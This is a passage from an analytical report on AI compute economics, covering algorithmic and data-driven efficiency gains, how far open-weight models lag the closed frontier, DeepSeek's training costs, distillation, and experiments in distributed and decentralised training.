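The ranges aren't all of the same kind. Some are statistical confidence intervals and others are personal judgements.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

If algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, they became about 22,000 times more efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the innovations responsible.

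They began with ablations on a small transformer, and most of the individual changes saved less than half of the compute. The gains also overlap, so multiplying them, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, while the combined changes gave 7.9-fold. Generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

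They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run.

Suppose error is proportional to F⁻ᵅ with the old method and F⁻ᵝ with the new one, where F is training compute and β is larger than α. To match a new-method run of size F, the old method needs compute proportional to F to the power β/α. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new method's, so it grows as F to the power (β/α − 1). If β is a quarter larger than α, the gain rises about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute would then get less than a fifth of the leader's efficiency gain from the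 same published method.

Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the switch to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain in training efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling) adds 3.7-fold. Smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At very small budgets, the gain over the same period may be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

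Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on the baseline model. A series of ever larger transformers with one further refinement becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM. The same series is always twice as efficient as a standard transformer, so its rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Some of the historical "algorithmic progress" may therefore come from applying larger budgets to a few old ideas. If so, it would slow when budgets stopped growing.

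The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues apply the results to training runs about five orders of magnitude larger than the experiments. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

Epoch AI thinks better data explain much of the rest of the improvement. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text.

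In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this at a small scale by comparing the gains from successive open model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with the gains from open datasets of the same period. The datasets grew from about 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit to far larger collections, filtered by classifiers that predict which text will help. Most of the gain came from the data, although Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Their comparison starts in 2019, after the switch to transformers, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who also found only modest gains from later design changes. Small experiments could also miss a change that helps only in large runs.

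The two explanations have different consequences for followers, because anyone can download a better public dataset and benefit from it at any scale, while an innovation that pays off only at scale mostly benefits developers who already have the compute. But the best data aren't necessarily public, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on theirs.

### Whether finding better algorithms takes compute

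A developer with little compute could take the lead only by finding methods that the leader lacks, and the search may itself need a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and found that the largest had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. An idea could also work only at large scale. Reasoning training would probably not have helped a model as small as GPT-2, so a small laboratory might have tried it and dropped it.

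Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of the two, its compute per employee should follow relative prices:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a laboratory short of chips can make up for it with more or better researchers. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers achieve little without more compute.

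The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. Their second version measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

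Each estimate is weak evidence on its own. Both use only 27 observations, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs are the smaller part of R&D compute.

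The exercise does show that the answer depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models. If they are, a clever team with few chips can compete in research, and so can a company that uses AI systems as researchers. If they aren't, the search for new methods favours the same companies as training does. Past advances suggest that they aren't, but this evidence comes from a period when compute was growing quickly and there was little reason to economise on it.

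*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of compute for training as a separate bottleneck from a shortage of compute for experiments. The distinction matters for innovations that help only at scale, because a laboratory might discover one with little compute and still lack enough to benefit from it. Epoch AI's author expects compute to be a strong constraint but thinks better data, such as improved reinforcement learning environments, might offer a way around it.

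### Which condition the measurements favour

The measurements best fit *costly lead, cheap copy*. The most capable models in these datasets generally come from very large training runs, while the compute needed to match a given score falls several-fold or more each year by nearly every estimate.

*Costly lead, costly copy* would require rates near the bottom of the published ranges. At 1.5-fold a year, which the confidence intervals don't rule out, the compute needed for a given capability takes almost six years to fall tenfold. Leaders could also slow copying if they managed to restrict access to their models' outputs. The fastest rates include the benefit of learning from other models' outputs, so without that access followers might improve at closer to the threefold annual rate for pre-training. Even at that rate, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about two years.

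The data give little support to *cheap lead*, but they are also poorly suited to detecting it. Fitted curves describe the methods developers have used, at the budgets they had. They can't be used to predict how a method that nobody has scaled up would perform, or what a leader's methods would achieve for a developer with a hundredth of the chips.

Benchmark scores are also limited evidence that developers can copy advanced models with little compute. A small model that matches a larger one's score may do worse on untested tasks, particularly if its developer trained it with the benchmark in mind. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure how fast that phase is becoming more efficient, although much recent progress has come from it.

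## The record of how quickly other developers catch up

Release dates show how long other developers have taken to catch up, whatever the effects of money, secrecy and copying. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between the release of the first model with a given capability and the release of another developer's model that matches it. Most of the data compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

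### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January. Epoch compared models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of them.

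This test is lenient. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. K2.6 would still count as having caught up if it came out ahead in one resample in twenty. Requiring the later model to have the higher best estimate instead raised the average lag to six months. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag differs more between the two tests than between the two periods, so it's hard to tell whether the gap is widening.

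Averaging over days also adds waiting time, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Measuring on release day gives a shorter lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

The most detailed comparison of hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

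AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model at the time. On long attacks, V4-Pro therefore lags by more than the 4 to 7 months AISI reports overall. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

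For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. So the gap narrowed on cyber tasks, while it widened slightly on Epoch AI's general index. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought a sharp jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

Most later measurements are at the longer end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber index in October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according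 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How many developers have trained at the largest scale

These lags describe the best follower at each date. Counting the developers that have trained very large models shows how many followers there are. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models, up to mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first was GPT-4 in March 2023, according to its *Data on AI Models*. The table sorts the 33 by release date and the developer's home country.

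| Release year | US | China | France | Saudi Arabia | Total | Developers passing 10²⁵ for the first time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| 2025, to mid-year | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Twelve developers appear on the list, but OpenAI and Google alone made 14 of the 33 models. A company that passes the line may not remain a competitor. Inflection AI passed it in 2023 and lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft the following March. The count is also approximate. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

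Far fewer models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The first was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI also puts Claude Opus 4 above that threshold, though it calls this estimate speculative. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes three models from two American companies, though OpenAI and Google disclose so little that the true number could be higher.

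These counts can be used to roughly test the power law from the economic models, in which the exponent a describes how quickly the number of actors falls as budgets grow. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵, the count fell about tenfold for a hundredfold increase in compute, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ it fell from 33 to 2, for an exponent of about 1.2. The counts are of models rather than developers, and 10²⁶ was a new level at the time, so the second exponent should fall as more companies reach that level. Still, a single exponent doesn't fit both ranges. When training costs fall, the number of developers grows by the largest proportion just behind the frontier, where few have yet been able to train.

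Epoch AI finds that every model to top its index since 2023 came from the US. It also finds that Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg calculates in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the US and China together have nearly all frontier training compute.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

Most of the open-weight models that have kept the lag short are not on the list of 33, because they were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The best documented of them is DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million.

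The report also gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, as in the earlier H100 example, the GPU-hours amount to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two figures agree well, so the reported hours are plausible.

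DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that the $5.6 million leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and is based on a low rental price for the chips. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for each cloud chip, the same run would cost about $15.6 million.

Several techniques reduced the compute or the time needed. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing mechanism selects a small part of the network for each token. If every token had used the whole network, training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. That network would also have been a better model, so the real saving is smaller. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and overlapped communication with computation because the H800's links are slow. It had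 also developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text and mainly saves memory when the model runs.

V3 was less of a break with the past than its reputation suggests. It came 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the compute. A 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency would have been enough to match GPT-4 with that much compute, although V3 scored higher, with an ECI score of 133 against 126.

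DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, having trained V3 further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the training method, GRPO, reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a later paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $294,000, about 5% of the reported cost of V3. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, while open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10²⁵.

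Investors reacted first, and Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value on 27 January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In China, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

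### Chinese open-weight developers since R1

Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all released strong open-weight models in 2025, with training runs about the size of DeepSeek's. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 (July 2025) took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, Qwen3-235B (July 2025) 4.8 × 10²⁴, and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) 5.8 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴, just short of the 10²⁵ threshold.

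CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. Kimi K3 followed in July. That month, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. Epoch AI cautions that these rankings are misleading because, for example, most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

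Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes every gain to post-training. So Z.ai improved its best model within about two months without a new pre-training run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work".

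A model that is half a year behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Lower prices add to the concern. AISI estimates that a long network attack costs about $85 in model fees with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

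### The role of distillation

American companies attribute part of this record to distillation, in the loose sense of training on a rival model's text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, Epoch AI calculates, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. That is under 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, but a lot for post-training. The US companies want Washington to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

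Outsiders have little direct evidence of which developers train on the outputs of other developers' models. Some researchers look for words and phrases that two models share unusually often, and on that basis DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, isn't sure how much to trust this method, and he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek has said that it didn't deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many of them. Because so much online text now comes from chatbots, some copying is unintentional.

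DeepSeek tested distillation by using R1 to write 800,000 worked examples, around 4 billion tokens, and training smaller models on them, including several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On a mathematics competition called AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. A few billion tokens thus transferred much of R1's skill to the larger model and less to the smaller one. They replaced only part of the work of building these models, because Alibaba had already pre-trained them.

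Ho tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On the mathematics benchmark MATH alone, it reduced the pre-training compute needed by orders of magnitude, but on the science questions the reduction was only several-fold, which suggests that narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. For a broader measure, he used Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods used to train Olmo 3, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit. He concludes that distillation probably makes up for having several times less compute, but not ten times less. He adds that reasoning skills usually need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower still has to do for itself.

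### Testing the catch-up formula

For a follower on a constant budget, the catch-up formula, ln(r)/ln(g), gives a lag of 15 to 25 months if the compute gap r is tenfold and the yearly efficiency gain g is 3- to 6-fold. Most lags measured since the start of 2026 are between four and seven months. Closing a tenfold gap in seven months would require efficiency to improve 52-fold a year, and closing it in four months would require a 1,000-fold yearly improvement.

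Tenfold is a reasonable but imprecise estimate of the gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, but Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative and gives none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the leaders' runs have since grown much faster than their followers', the puzzle is larger than these figures indicate.

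Followers' compute budgets have grown. DeepSeek's largest training run went from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 months, or about 2.25-fold a year. FLOP counts already include the benefit of cheaper chips, so g here covers only better algorithms and data. Distillation would then reduce r. The table gives the lag in months under two guesses about the size of that reduction.

| Assumptions for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute | 3-fold gains a year | 6-fold gains a year |
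| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant compute | 25 | 15 |
| Compute grows 2.25-fold a year | 14 | 11 |
| The same, and distillation is worth 3-fold | 8 | 6 |
| The same, and distillation is worth 5-fold | 4 | 3 |

The observed lags fall between those in the last two rows, and both guesses are within Ho's "several-fold". This is limited support, because nobody has measured the benefit of distillation well, and the formula can fit almost any lag if the multiplier is free to vary. But the calculation does show that distillation needn't make up for the whole tenfold gap, because ordinary progress and growing budgets cover the rest.

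Tuning to public benchmarks might explain the difference even if distillation plays little part. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's 4 to 6 months gives 8 to 12 months, close to the 11 to 14 months in the second row. Epoch AI thinks that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. However, people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and poor hosting may lower the scores. AISI's results also count against this explanation, because AISI found lags of only 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks it wrote itself, even though it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

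A follower also saves compute by knowing what works. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, academics who knew only its general design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using roughly half the training compute. It scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. He doubts that this kind of copying makes up for much of a tenfold gap in compute, since leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A follower that learns a method on its release day and then trains for three months would be at least three months late, so a four-month lag leaves at most a month for other work.

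The formula can also fail because it assumes that the leader needed all the compute it used. o1 was better than earlier models because of a new kind of post-training, which DeepSeek could reproduce on V3 for a small fraction of what V3 itself cost. The tenfold difference in total FLOP mattered little because both companies could carry out the new step. Leaders will probably keep their advantage from new post-training methods for longer once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training. However, GLM-5.3 is a sign that followers can still gain a lot from post-training alone in 2026.

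Growing budgets are the best documented of these explanations and account for roughly half of the difference between the formula and the record. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and shared knowledge could each account for most of the remainder, and the available data can't separate them. If leading developers managed to block distillation and the lag on private benchmarks then grew from six months to a year, that would show that distillation had accounted for much of the remainder.

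### Dependence on the leaders

Two of these explanations, distillation and knowledge of what works, apply only when another company has gone first, so they don't help a developer take the lead. Ho sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find new methods faster than the leaders, who have more compute for experiments and pay better. By his estimate, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even allowing for the cost of living. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

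Leaders can also keep their best models private, which would limit distillation and distort measurements of the lag. Those measurements start at public release, though a leader may have finished its model months earlier, and Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public test results. A follower could therefore be much more than four to seven months behind the best model inside a leading company.

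The open-weight lag also depends on what a few companies choose to publish. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed. Meta, whose chief executive called open source "the path forward" in July 2024, released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek also withheld their weights, the open-weight lag would immediately lengthen, even though just as many developers could train such models.

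## Trials of training across scattered computers

A few companies publish nearly all the strong open-weight models. If they stopped, people who can't afford a large training run might try to pool their chips over the internet, as several groups have already done at a small scale. Large companies have begun to spread single training runs across several of their own data centres. The two kinds of project share some methods but have different consequences.

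Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a paper on what these methods mean for governance, give them separate names because policy discussions often confuse them. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites. In *decentralised* training, many owners contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. (Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both.)

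### Why large runs stay in one place

A model trains on text in batches. Training across sites usually relies on data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes part of the batch and calculates how every weight should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, so that the copies stay identical for the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips update one another several times per second.

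A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per number, sent and received over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second, one exchange takes:

2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 235,000 updates, and the same run over the internet would last about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). *Decentralized Training Looms*, an article by Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, estimates that links inside a data centre are 100 to 1,000 times faster than the internet.

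### Exchanging less data

Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps, say 100, without contacting the others. It then sends only the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now. The groups average the differences:

Δ = average over all groups of (θ_start − θ_group)

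Here θ stands for the model's weights. In the simplest version, the groups subtract Δ from the shared starting weights, which gives the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results by adding momentum, so that each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. All the groups then continue from the updated weights.

Groups of computers that exchange data every 100 training steps send a hundredth as much as they would by exchanging it at every step. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. Later versions of the method also round the numbers to fewer bits, send only the largest changes, or send the model a piece at a time while training continues.

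The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and this reduces the model's quality more as the number of groups grows. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a central run to reach the same performance, but nobody has tested close to that many.

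### Runs with many owners

Prime Intellect, a startup, trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each, all belonging to participants it had approved. The model has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. The participants used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges, alternating about 38 minutes of training with about 8 minutes of synchronising.

Over 800 machines took part in training Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2. The company used reinforcement learning to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters, so the project involved no new pre-training. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is writing practice answers, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. A later evaluation suggested that INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, although Kryś and colleagues note that the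 cause might be reinforcement learning in general rather than the scattered machines. Prime Intellect used a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training run.

The largest well-documented run is Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). A scoring program checked whether each participant's contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded the contributions that did. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with at most 20 at once and 16.9 on average. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Each round of training took 20 minutes and exchanging the results took 70 seconds, although the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

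The table compares these models with centrally trained ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to choose the best ending for a short text. Lidin and colleagues ran all the tests. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, the rule used earlier for DeepSeek V3.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
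| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | One developer's cluster | 7 billion | 8 × 10²² | 41.7% | 76.2% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet, approved participants | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One developer's cluster | 65 billion | 5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 82.9% |
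| Llama 2 70B | One developer's cluster | 70 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 84.3% |

INTELLECT-1 did worse than the smaller Llama 2 model. Epoch AI makes a more favorable comparison on its general capability index, where INTELLECT-1 would score about the same as a small Qwen model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. Consilience, by the startup Nous Research, did no better than random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

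Covenant-72B is the first of these models to come close to centrally trained models of its size. It beat K2 on three of seven tests and Llama 2 70B on two. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models were trained on different data with different recipes.

Matching Llama 2 is also a modest result for 2026, because Meta released that model 32 months before the Covenant report. If training efficiency tripled each year in between, a centralized run with current methods would need about a nineteenth of Llama 2's compute, whereas Covenant-72B used a little over half. The scattered chips are probably not the main reason for this gap, because K2, a centralized run from 2024, used slightly more compute for similar results. But anyone who wants an open model can download a much better one than Covenant-72B.

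Other companies claim larger or broader runs. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, before Covenant, though the number of parameters is a poor guide to compute or quality. The company has since started training the model again and promises to publish the weights and test results. Pluralis ran a training job for an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of different GPUs, including gaming ones, according to *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer by an advocate of the approach. Pluralis divides the model among the machines, so no participant needs enough memory to hold all of it. Of all these runs, this one is closest to ordinary people pooling their computers, but its model is small.

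### One company with many sites

Google's latest version of DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo, is meant for a company that owns all the chips. Groups of chips train without waiting for one another. A central program collects model updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that breaks down catches up when it returns. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In Google's tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

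*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters and finds about the same quality at each size. Its results for 1.2 million chips come from a simulation, while the real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. For the simulation, the researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year, so that one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. They calculated that eight independent groups would do useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for conventional training that can drop failed chips.

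A company with enough money doesn't need DiLoCo to link its sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern US, next to power plants with spare capacity. The run would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as training Grok 4. The sites would synchronise after every batch, about every five seconds, over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

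Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart. According to *multicluster training*, a collection of notes on the practice, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft considers training across data centres inevitable at the largest scales. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses, which are simpler to run and can handle any future training method. It expects them to link sites when they can't get enough power in one place.

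Training across scattered sites removes a limit on the size of the leading developers' training runs, but it doesn't add a developer at the frontier. Kryś and colleagues expect it to reinforce the leaders' dominance. Regulators can probably also find sites that each draw hundreds of megawatts.

### How far pooled runs are from the frontier

Pooling scattered chips doesn't reduce the compute that a capability requires, so it could add actors only by gathering enough chips from people who own few. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Covenant-72B, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, still used only about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, and the frontier has probably moved since. The network that trained it could perform about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly 1/300 of the capacity of one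 of the largest data centres.

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up after five and a half years. But the 20-fold average starts from tiny early projects. From INTELLECT-1's report in December 2024 to Covenant's in March 2026, compute grew only eightfold, or about fivefold a year. At that rate, the gap wouldn't close. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the early growth may not last.

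Finding chips seems to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Epoch AI calculated that more compression would allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, and Covenant-72B came close to that size with very little time spent waiting on communication. But its organisers had to lengthen the training schedule because fewer participants contributed than planned.

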